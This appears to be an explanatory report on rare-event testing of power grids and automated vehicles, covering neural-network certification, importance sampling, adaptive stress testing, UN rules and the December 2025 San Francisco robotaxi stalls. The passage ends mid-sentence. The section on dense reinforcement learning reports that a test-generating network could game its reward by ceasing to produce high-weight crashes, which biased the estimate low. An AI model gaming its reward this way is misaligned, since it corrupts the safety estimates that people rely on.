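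Kim, Bucklew and Dobson (2013), in *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts*, applied splitting to a blackout simulator, which let them efficiently estimate the probability distribution of blackout sizes. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a version for network simulators in general that uses preset levels and saved checkpoints.

A related method, subset simulation, sets each level during the run so that a fixed share of cases passes. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) uses it to estimate how often generators lose synchronism after a disturbance. If the 10% of cases closest to instability pass each of three stages, and 40% of the cases after the third stage are unstable, the estimated probability of instability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500.

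These methods need careful tuning. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) notes that a single stage may still need a huge number of samples because a large grid has so many possible states. A poor measure of progress could also misdirect the search. In the Iberian blackout, voltages rose and power stations disconnected before automatic schemes began cutting off customers, so a simulation that measured progress by lost demand would have abandoned many dangerous runs. Errors in the assumed failure rates also carry over to the final probability.

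### Generating demand and weather scenarios

An outage that is harmless on a mild day may be disastrous on a cold one, so testers also need realistic combinations of demand, wind and sunshine. A generative model can produce many of them. It turns random noise and information such as a weather forecast into one possible day, and different noise gives a different day. Researchers have tried several kinds, including variational autoencoders (VAEs), which decode a short random code into a day; generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to generate days that a second network misclassifies as real; and diffusion models, which start with pure noise and remove it in steps.

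A scenario generator can only be trusted on extreme weather if its output has been compared with real extremes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for ice on wind turbines in *Physics-Aware LLM-Based Probabilistic Wind Power Scenario Generation under Extreme Icing Conditions*, using minute-by-minute data from two turbines in North China. Their model has the same basic design as a language model but predicts the next power reading instead of the next word. They trained it on earlier icing periods and tested it on later ones.

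The paper scored each method on how well its whole spread of scenarios matched the power actually produced, with lower scores being better. The paper's own method scored 0.121, compared with 0.145 for a diffusion model, 0.162 for a GAN and 0.189 for a VAE. Its scenarios broke the turbines' physical limits, such as the maximum rate at which power can change, in 2.85% of cases, compared with 6.58% for the diffusion model.

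Enforcing those limits made the scenarios less varied. In the most volatile icing periods, the standard limits cut the violation rate from 7.0% to 3.3% but reduced variety by 14%. Stricter limits cut the rate to 2.4% but reduced variety by 28%. This matters in stress testing because a rule that removes impossible jumps in power may also remove jumps that could happen but are missing from the record.

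The comparison with real icing is useful evidence about single turbines. But the danger to a grid comes from many wind farms icing up together, as in Texas in January 2026. Data from two turbines cannot show how often that happens.

### Training the generator on the cost of decisions

A scenario can be statistically accurate without helping an operator make a better decision. Underestimating demand may force the operator to cut off customers, for example, while overestimating it by the same amount only wastes some reserve. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch*, therefore train the generator to reduce the cost of the decisions that its scenarios lead to:

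1. The generator produces a set of demand scenarios for the next day.
2. An optimiser schedules power stations and reserves to minimise the day-ahead cost plus the worst expected real-time cost within a Wasserstein budget around those scenarios.
3. The program applies the schedule to the demand that actually occurred and calculates the total cost, including penalties for unmet demand.
4. It works out how a small change in each scenario would have changed this cost, and adjusts the generator accordingly.

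To save computing time, a second network learns which scenarios to pass to the optimiser. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a 14-bus grid with real demand from a city in southern China, using 2022 for training and 2023 for testing. The table gives average operating costs in US dollars. The "separate" generators modelled demand at each of the 11 places independently, while the "joint" ones learned how demand in different places moves together.

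| Generator | Separate, trained for statistical fit | Joint, trained for statistical fit | Joint, trained on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 374,706 | 355,685 | 349,500 |
| GAN | 372,536 | 354,610 | 352,121 |
| Diffusion | 367,380 | 360,903 | 354,622 |

Zhou and colleagues report savings of 0.80% to 2.02% from training on cost. Dividing the savings in their table by $311,305, the cost with a perfect forecast, gives those figures. Dividing by the costs in the table's middle column instead gives 0.7% to 1.7%. Modelling demand jointly saved as much or more, at 1.8% to 5.1%, which is further evidence that dependence between components deserves attention.

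The results are averages over an ordinary year, with no separate test on extreme events. Training on cost gives rare disasters more weight because unmet demand is so expensive, but only if the training data includes them. After a year without a disaster, the generator may even learn to stop producing severe days, because planning for them made the schedule more expensive and they never came.

In *Robust Energy Storage Operation via Generative Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu and Yeh come closer to measuring rare losses. Their method decides when to charge a battery given uncertain electricity prices, and uses a neural network to choose the shift budget for each situation. In tests under distribution shift, it did best on conditional value at risk, the average loss across a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. This measure suits stress testing better than average cost,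 but it too reflects only the bad outcomes in the test data.

### Neural networks for optimal power flow

Searching for failures and training on cost both involve solving optimal power flow problems repeatedly. A neural network trained on solved examples can approximate the generator outputs from the demand at each bus. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, report that such networks were 40 to 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver, depending on network design and grid size.

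A neural network that is accurate on average may still produce a setting that is outside a generator's limits or overloads a line. Testing it on thousands of demand patterns gives only a lower bound on its worst error. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) showed how to compute the largest violation over a continuous range of demand.

The method relies on the network's ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of z. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent these two cases exactly with one variable b that is 0 or 1.

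Here is an invented example with one neuron. A town's demand d is between 60 and 100 MW. A local generator can supply up to 20 MW, and the rest arrives on a line that can carry 82 MW. The neural network sets the generator's output to

p = 1.2a, where a = max(0, z) and z = d − 80

Since z lies between −20 and 20, the neuron is equivalent to four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 20b, a ≤ z + 20(1 − b)

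If b = 0, the first and third constraints make a equal to 0, and the second allows this only when z is 0 or less. If b = 1, the second and fourth make a equal to z, and the first requires z to be 0 or more. The solver then searches for the d and b that maximise p − 20, the amount by which the network's output exceeds the generator's limit. There is no violation when b = 0, so the maximum is at b = 1 and d = 100, where p is 24 MW, 4 MW over the limit. A tester whose highest sample was 96 MW would have seen an output of 19.2 MW and found no violation.

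A network with 150 such neurons has up to 2^150 on/off patterns. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but the computation can still grow very quickly with network size.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation is faster because it replaces the bend in each neuron's response with straight lines that are guaranteed to lie above or below it. Take the flow on the town's line, which is d − 1.2a. To bound the flow from above, we need a lower bound on a. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do, because max(0, z) is never less than αz. Hence

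flow ≤ d − 1.2α(d − 80)

With α = 0, the bound is d, which reaches 100 MW. With α = 1, it is 96 − 0.2d, which reaches 84 MW at the lowest demand. Both exceed the line's 82 MW limit, so neither proves that the line is safe or that it would overload. With α = 5/6, the terms in d cancel and the bound is 80 MW for every level of demand, which gives a robustness certificate for the line. This bound is also exact, since the flow is 80 MW when demand is 80 MW.

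Real verification programs adjust thousands of slopes like α to tighten the bound. If that isn't enough, they split the problem into cases where a given neuron is on or off, and bound each case separately. A program that runs out of time still returns a valid upper bound, but it may be far above the true worst case.

### How much worse the worst case is

Venzke and colleagues tested grids with 9 to 300 buses, using DC power flow and neural networks with 150 neurons. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table compares the largest violations found in 100,000 sampled demand patterns with the largest anywhere in that range, averaged over five neural networks per grid.

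| Buses | Generator limit: samples | Generator limit: whole range | Line limit: samples | Line limit: whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 162 | 228.0 MW | 1,563.3 MW | 180.0 MW | 974.1 MW |
| 300 | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

Across all the grids, the worst violations were on average 6.7 times as large as those in the samples. For lines on the 118-bus grid, they were 32.7 times as large. On the 57-bus grid, the method certified that no demand in the range would lead the network to overload a line.

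Sampling misses the worst cases because they lie at the edges of the demand range. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If the worst case requires every load to be in the tenth of its range nearest a particular end, an independent random sample has a 1 in 10^99 chance of landing there.

Real demand is equally unlikely to fall there. Neighbouring towns share the same weather, so demand in one is unlikely to be at its maximum while demand in the next is at its minimum. Some of these enormous violations may therefore come from unrealistic demand patterns. The method accepts any linear restrictions on the loads, so engineers could exclude such patterns before deciding whether a network is dangerous.

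Venzke and colleagues also reduced the violations without retraining the networks, by narrowing the demand range from 60–100% to 68–92%. On three grids, this cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value. A utility can therefore train a network on a wider range of demand than the network will face in use.

Venzke and colleagues sped up the calculation by fixing every neuron that was always on or always off in their samples, which was more than half of the neurons. This weakens the guarantee, because an input outside the samples could in principle switch one of those neurons, and the search would miss it.

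### Certificates for AC power flow

AC power flow is harder to certify because its equations multiply voltages by currents. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) cite an earlier study that could not find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

Giraud and colleagues have since used bound propagation to compute bounds for grids with up to 793 buses. They also added these bounds to the training loss, so that training reduced the network's worst possible violations as well as its average error. The table shows how far voltages could exceed their limits, as a percentage of nominal voltage, for networks that predict the voltage at every bus.

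| Buses | Ordinary training: worst in test set | Ordinary training: certified bound | Worst-case training: worst in test set | Worst-case training: certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 344% | 0% | 13% |
| 118 | 3% | 132% | 2% | 38% |
| 300 | 13% | 273% | 8% | 37% |
| 793 | 1% | 5,300% | 5% | 35% |

The new training made the bounds far tighter, even though it barely changed the results on test samples and worsened them on the largest grid. It also eliminated line overloads across the whole range on the 57-bus grid.

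The ratios between the columns are less informative than those of Venzke and colleagues, who solved their problems to completion. Giraud and colleagues stopped each search after 100 or 300 seconds, so part of the gap comes from real danger and part from a loose bound. A bound of 5,300% is of very little use for predicting what the network would do. Even 35% is too large to establish safety, because the transformer relay near Granada tripped at 10% above nominal. Giraud and colleagues accept that their bound may need to fall further before operators can widely use such networks.

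A drawback of worst-case training is that the predicted voltages can match actual demand less closely. The voltages a network predicts imply a certain demand at each bus, which may differ from the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the average error at individual loads rose from 10.5% to 15.1% for ordinary (active) power and from 18.3% to 28.0% for reactive power. A certificate that voltages stay within limits is less useful if those voltages correspond to a different demand from the one the grid is serving.

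Giraud and colleagues also tested networks that predict only generator settings, with a conventional program calculating the rest of the grid's state. The resulting solutions always meet the actual demand, and on the 118-bus grid the certified violation of generator voltage limits was zero to two decimal places. But bound propagation can't pass through the conventional program, so the certificate doesn't cover line flows or voltages elsewhere on the grid.

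### What the certificates leave out

Both studies consider demand only up to 100% of each load's reference value. Venzke and colleagues explain that above this level the optimal power flow often has no solution unless the operator cuts off customers. The certificates therefore cover demand only up to roughly the level at which an emergency begins. Without power cuts, Texas demand in February 2021 would have been 14% above ERCOT's most extreme scenario, so a certificate covering all demand up to that scenario would not have applied.

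They also assume a fixed grid layout. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, and losing any one of them changes how power flows through the rest. Venzke and colleagues needed about five minutes per neural network on average to tighten the bounds and compute the worst violations. At that rate, covering every single-line outage would take about 15 hours and covering all 17,205 pairs about two months, not counting the time to train new neural networks. The number of combinations again becomes a problem, though an operator could begin with the outages that an attacker-defender search finds most damaging.

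Errors in the grid model are harder to deal with. A certificate based on DC power flow does not cover voltage. The AC certificates cover it only once the grid has settled, and are valid only if the recorded properties of every line are correct. They also don't model relays, so they could not have revealed the unsuitable protection settings that contributed to the Iberian blackout.

An operator can catch some of a neural network's bad recommendations before acting on them. Giraud and colleagues point out that a generator's setting is easy to force back within its limits, unlike voltages and line flows, which depend on the whole grid. A conventional power flow calculation can check voltages and line flows for the current demand and grid layout, including cases outside the certified range. This check removes much of the neural network's speed advantage, and if it uses the same model of the grid,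 it will repeat that model's errors.

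## Estimating crash rates by making rare events common in simulation

Engineers can certify a power line against a fixed limit in megawatts, but correct driving is harder to define. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it. Whether that is correct depends partly on how much it endangers other people. The paper therefore proposes estimating the probability that a measure of danger, such as the time left before a collision, crosses a threshold in ordinary traffic, instead of proving that the car drives correctly.

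Simulation can estimate crash rates without the hundreds of millions of road miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But if simulated traffic is as safe as real traffic, the car has to cover just as many simulated miles. Importance sampling reduces the number of miles by making dangerous events common in the simulation and then correcting the estimated crash rate for that change.

### How the weights work

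Suppose a car crashes with probability p on each simulated trip. After n trips, the share that ended in a crash has a relative standard error of

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Estimating the crash rate with a 10% error requires an expected number of crashes, np, of about 100. If the probability of a crash on each trip, p, is one in a million, that takes 100 million trips.

Now write P(x) for the probability of trip x in ordinary traffic, where x lists everything the other road users do. Let A(x) be 1 if the car crashes on that trip and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is the sum of P(x)A(x) over all possible trips, and multiplying and dividing by another probability q(x) leaves it unchanged:

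p = Σ P(x) A(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × A(x)

The right-hand side is an average over trips drawn from q. Testers can therefore simulate trips from q, where crashes are common, and weight each crash by P(x)/q(x).

Suppose the car crashes on 10% of trips under q, and every crash has the same weight. That weight must be 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The relative error is now √(0.9/(0.1n)), or 3/√n. It falls to 10% with 900 trips instead of 100 million.

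In practice, the weights vary. A trip's weight is the product of the ratios at each of its many short steps. If the simulation raises the probability that a driver cuts in dangerously at a given step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the ratio is 0.001 when the driver cuts in and 1.11 otherwise. Each such step multiplies the average squared weight by about 1.11, and the number of trips needed grows roughly in proportion. Three altered steps multiply the average squared weight by only 1.4, but 100 multiply it by about 37,000. Altering every driver all the time would therefore lose most of the gain.

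### Crashes that the altered simulation never produces

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if q gives some probability to every trip that could end in a crash. Suppose cars cutting in cause 0.6 crashes per million trips and drivers running red lights cause 0.4, for a true rate of one per million. A tester makes cut-in crashes happen on 10% of simulated trips, but nobody runs a red light in the altered simulation.

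After 900 trips, the tester has seen about 90 crashes and reports 0.6 per million with a standard error of 10%. The true rate is nearly seven standard errors higher. A million trips would shrink the reported standard error to 0.3% without moving the estimate closer to the true rate. The sample variance does not reveal this gap, because it measures only the spread among the simulated trips.

Making red-light crashes possible but very rare, say one in 10 million altered trips, barely helps. Each crash would then have a weight of 4, and the estimate would be unbiased in theory. But only about one set of 900 trips in 11,000 would contain such a crash, and the estimate from that set would be more than 4,000 times too high. The estimates from all the other sets would leave out red-light crashes. Testers can leave some trips unaltered so that no kind of crash becomes impossible, but a kind that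 occurs only in unaltered trips still takes millions of those trips to appear.

### Training background vehicles to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, trained a neural network to decide when another driver should do something dangerous. Their simulation works as follows:

1. A model fitted to recorded human driving gives each background vehicle a probability for each of 33 actions, every tenth of a second. The actions are 31 levels of braking or acceleration and a lane change to either side.
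2. A measure of criticality identifies the vehicle and manoeuvre that pose the greatest danger to the tested car over roughly the next second.
3. If nothing is dangerous, all the vehicles follow the ordinary model and the trip's weight stays the same.
4. Otherwise, the neural network sets the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre, anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%. The vehicle's other actions share the remaining probability in their usual proportions, and all other vehicles drive normally.
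5. The program multiplies the trip's weight by the ratio of the ordinary probability to the altered one.

Only one vehicle departs from ordinary behaviour at any moment, and only at critical moments, which keeps the weights from varying wildly.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. Feng and colleagues derived the reward from the variance of the estimate, which is

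average of (A × weight²) − p²

Since p is fixed, lowering the first term makes the test more efficient. A training trip that ends in a crash therefore receives a penalty based on its weight, and any other trip receives zero. Crashes that are fairly likely in ordinary traffic but rare in the altered simulation have the largest weights, so the network learns to produce them more often.

The highest possible reward is zero, so a network that generated its own training trips could increase its reward by no longer producing the crashes with the largest weights. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, crashes became more frequent as training went on, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They solved the problem by collecting the training trips with a fixed rule, under which the most critical vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

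### The curse of rarity

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even with a sound reward in a simpler experiment, in which the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points for each crash it caused. Feng and colleagues then discarded every moment at which the background vehicles' actions made no real difference to the outcome, which removed 80.5% of trips entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. They joined up the remaining moments, which makes the learning "dense". The same algorithm then learned to cause crashes, including one in which three vehicles boxed the car in.

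Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why this works. At each update, training estimates the direction in which to adjust the network by averaging over a batch of data. Uneventful moments contribute nothing to this direction on average, but each adds random noise. If a share ρ of the data is critical, and the noise is about the same size everywhere, then

variance using all the data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical data

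If one moment in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger. The assumption about noise fits best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random, so the high variance may prevent the network from ever starting to learn.

Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. They distinguish it from the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables, though driving has both problems. They also argue that the phrase "long tail" is misleading, because events can be too rare to learn from regardless of the shape of their distribution. Rarity becomes a bigger problem as cars get safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from.

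Liu and Feng suggest making better use of rare-event data, building models that generalise from less data, and reducing the number of dangerous situations, for example with roadside sensors. An earlier and longer version of their paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), points out that a driving model needs data on near misses as well as crashes, because near misses contain examples of successful avoidance.

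### Speed-ups in simulation and on test tracks

Feng and colleagues compared the number of tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
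| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The two-lane highway is the best check on bias, because Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million trips there in ordinary traffic. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the altered traffic, but after reweighting, the overall rate and the mix of crash types and severities matched within the precision of the test. That precision was limited because, at the reported rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million trips, the ordinary simulation produced only about 37 crashes. A type of crash that made up 5% of them would have appeared about twice, so the comparison could easily have missed its absence from the altered traffic.

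The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. It drove on a 4 km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator that followed the car's movements and sent it their positions by radio, so the car could crash into them repeatedly without damage. It didn't have to detect the virtual vehicles with its own sensors, so the results concern its decisions and not its perception.

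The evidence for a 100,000-fold speed-up on the tracks is weaker than the evidence for a 1,000- to 2,000-fold speed-up in simulation. With the full traffic model, each track test would still have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so Feng and colleagues used a simpler model of human driving. Nobody drove the 25 million laps used for comparison, so that figure must come from the estimated crash rate. If the altered traffic missed some crashes, both the car's safety and the speed-up are overstated.

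### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an open-source traffic simulator, extends this method to more kinds of hazards. It uses dense reinforcement learning to adjust how often hazards occur, and adds jaywalking pedestrians, swerving cyclists, road works and bad weather to the original's dangerous drivers. For each hazard, the user specifies what triggers it, what happens and how likely it is.

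In October 2026 the same group proposed that independent testers give automated vehicles two tests (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). The first is a competency test, similar to a human driving test. The second estimates the crash rate by importance sampling, and it sets the probability of dangerous manoeuvres with a formula based on criticality instead of a trained network.

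That formula measures danger by how likely a human driver would be to crash in the tested car's place. This is practical when testers can't look inside the car's software. But an automated car may fail in situations that a human would handle easily. The simulation does not make those situations more common, so these failures could remain too rare to observe.

One reason for the competency test comes from a study cited by Liu and colleagues, which found that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They take this as evidence against concentrating on rare cases. The finding does show that ordinary driving needs testing, but unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per mile. If 98% of miles were ordinary and had 90% of the crashes, the crash rate in the other 2% would be more than five times as high.

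Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to a newer version of Autoware. It passed 6 of 14 competencies. It never hit a car that cut in, but it collided in 79% of cases in which a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk and 71% of cases in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. The second test took about 3,500 simulated laps and 936 hours, and produced an estimate of one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is research software that may be well behind commercial systems, so these results provide little evidence about the safety of robotaxis.

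The simulated traffic also exposed faults that nobody had written a test for. In one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck after replanning its route around a merging car, and its developers fixed the bug. At an intersection, Autoware stopped for a car facing a red light, because it predicted other vehicles' paths without accounting for traffic lights.

The roundabout fault casts doubt on the competency test. Liu and colleagues certify a competency "at a quantifiable confidence level" by assuming that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. But the roundabout fault appeared only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, and similar positions caused no trouble. A pass is therefore good evidence about the tested cases but doesn't certify robustness.

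### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling estimates how often a car crashes. Adaptive stress testing, which Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed, looks for the most likely way in which it could crash. The search controls the environment, such as a pedestrian's movements or the errors in a sensor, and tries to maximise

log P(u₁|s₁) + log P(u₂|s₂) + log P(u₃|s₃) + …

subject to the trip ending in a failure. Here P(u|s) is the probability of disturbance u in situation s. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

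Suppose a car crashes if a pedestrian steps out suddenly, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or if three independent sensor errors occur in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The log probabilities add up to −6.9 for the pedestrian and −9.0 for the sensor errors, so the search ranks the pedestrian crash higher.

Most trips end safely, so the search needs a way to learn from them. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives the standard solution: subtract the miss distance from the reward when a trip ends without a failure. A trip in which a pedestrian passes one metre from the car then scores better than one in which the pedestrian passes ten metres away. The penalty must be large enough that any failure outscores any safe trip, or the search will favour uneventful trips. Finding a failure usually earns no bonus, so failures are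 ranked only by their likelihood.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's best-known success, its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions with other aircraft. In simulated encounters, the search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the development team. They also searched for cases in which ACAS X did worse than the existing system, TCAS, and the results increased their confidence that ACAS X was safer. This work contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted.

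*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning identified failures more efficiently than an older tree-search method, and that those failures were more likely to occur.

The most likely failure is a good place to start fixing a system because it tends to be more plausible than a worst case. But its probability can be far below the total failure rate. If the most likely path to a crash has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and 10,000 other paths are each a tenth as likely, the total is about 1 in 100,000. Fixing the most likely path would then reduce the crash rate by only 0.1%.

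### How well simulated crashes match real ones

Both methods depend on the probabilities assigned to other people's behaviour, and the critical actions are so rare that tiny errors in those probabilities matter. If an action's true probability is one in a million, an error of one in a million can double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

In Liu and colleagues' simulation of Mcity, human-driven cars crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The mix of crash types was also similar to Ann Arbor's.

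But much of this agreement comes from how the simulator was tuned. Ordinary driving data contain too few crashes to model directly, so Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They then repeatedly adjust the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated crashes match recorded frequencies. Predicting crashes in a city whose records were not used for tuning would be a harder and more informative test.

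Matching the human crash rate also doesn't guarantee the right rate for an automated car. Suppose inattentive drivers look away for three seconds in one simulator and six in another, and that testers tune both to give three human crashes per million miles. If the automated car can avoid a driver who looks away for three seconds but not one who looks away for six, it will seem safe in the first simulator and dangerous in the second. Because the human crash rate is the same in both, testers need data on how drivers behave in the seconds before a crash to tell which simulator is more realistic.

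*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which retrieves records of similar real crashes and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. With these records, the drivers recognised danger earlier and responded more strongly as the collision approached, which made the simulated crashes unfold more like real ones. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, chose the vehicle most likely to cause trouble, which brought the mix of crash types closer to the real one.

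Crash records are selective because minor collisions often go unreported. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) therefore combined and weighted several datasets to cover everything from light contact to severe impacts. It described each crash with twelve numbers and compared the synthetic crashes with reference distributions built from real ones. Such work can make simulated crashes more realistic, but it doesn't establish how often crashes occur per mile.

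These estimates also leave out much of the driving environment. Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather for later work. Liu and colleagues again gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects, so its estimated crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something. They identify realistic sensor data and realistic human behaviour over long periods as the main remaining gaps. Generative simulators such as Waymo's can produce sensor data, but it is again uncertain whether their rare events look and unfold as they would on a road.

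### The UN regulation and the safety case

Regulators have not agreed on a single test or crash-rate estimate as proof of safety. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027 and require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared validation method.

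One legal instrument is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which sets out common requirements for countries to adopt in their own rules.

The UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's members of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be considered adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

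GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a web page that tracks the drafting of the Global Technical Regulation, lists the regulation's main elements. Manufacturers need a safety management system (organised procedures for finding and controlling risks). They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting after vehicles enter service. They must also submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.

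For example, a manufacturer might use a simulated crash rate to argue that its car is safe on city streets below 30 mph in daylight. To justify that rate, it would need evidence that the simulated drivers behave like real drivers on those streets, that the simulated car brakes as the real one does on a track, and that separate tests cover perception. An assessor who rejected the evidence about drivers would have to reject the crash rate too, however small its statistical error.

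The drafters deliberately gave this argument a central role. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service. Draft guidance listed on the same site includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. This approach suits a system that no fixed list of tests can cover, but it depends heavily on the assessor's skill and the manufacturer's openness. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

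Monitoring vehicles on the road can reveal some errors that simulation does not. If a manufacturer estimates one crash per million miles, a fleet that drives 10 million miles should have about 10 crashes. If it had 25, the estimate would almost certainly be wrong for those roads. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so a similar error in their estimated rate would take far longer to discover.

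## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 and Waymo's robotaxis

A simulated crash rate describes one automated car among human drivers. But the cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, remote staff and depots, so many can have problems at the same time, even in conditions that each can usually handle. This happened to Waymo on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

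### From the fire to the suspension of service

The timeline below combines three accounts. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports when the outage began and peaked, according to the utility PG&E. Waymo (2026) described what its fleet did that day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) provides city records of the emergency calls.

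| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First reports of dark traffic signals |
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's "significant outage" begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers, and Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Cars' requests to remote staff rise far above normal |
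| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about automated vehicles |

Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped abruptly at dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. It says some of these stops had causes other than the power cut, such as congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is actually the number of stops.

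Waymo and the city describe parts of the day differently. Waymo's blog post of 23 December, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says the company paused service as officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately. Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but the city's emergency management director said problems with the fleet began almost at once. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while city records show at least four.

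### How the requests piled up

Waymo's ADS treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. The assistant gives advice but does not steer. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

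Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection. Waymo says a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure", quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 60 remote assistants each handle 20 requests an hour, for a total capacity of 1,200. Demand is normally 800 requests an hour, but a blackout raises it to 2,400. After t hours,

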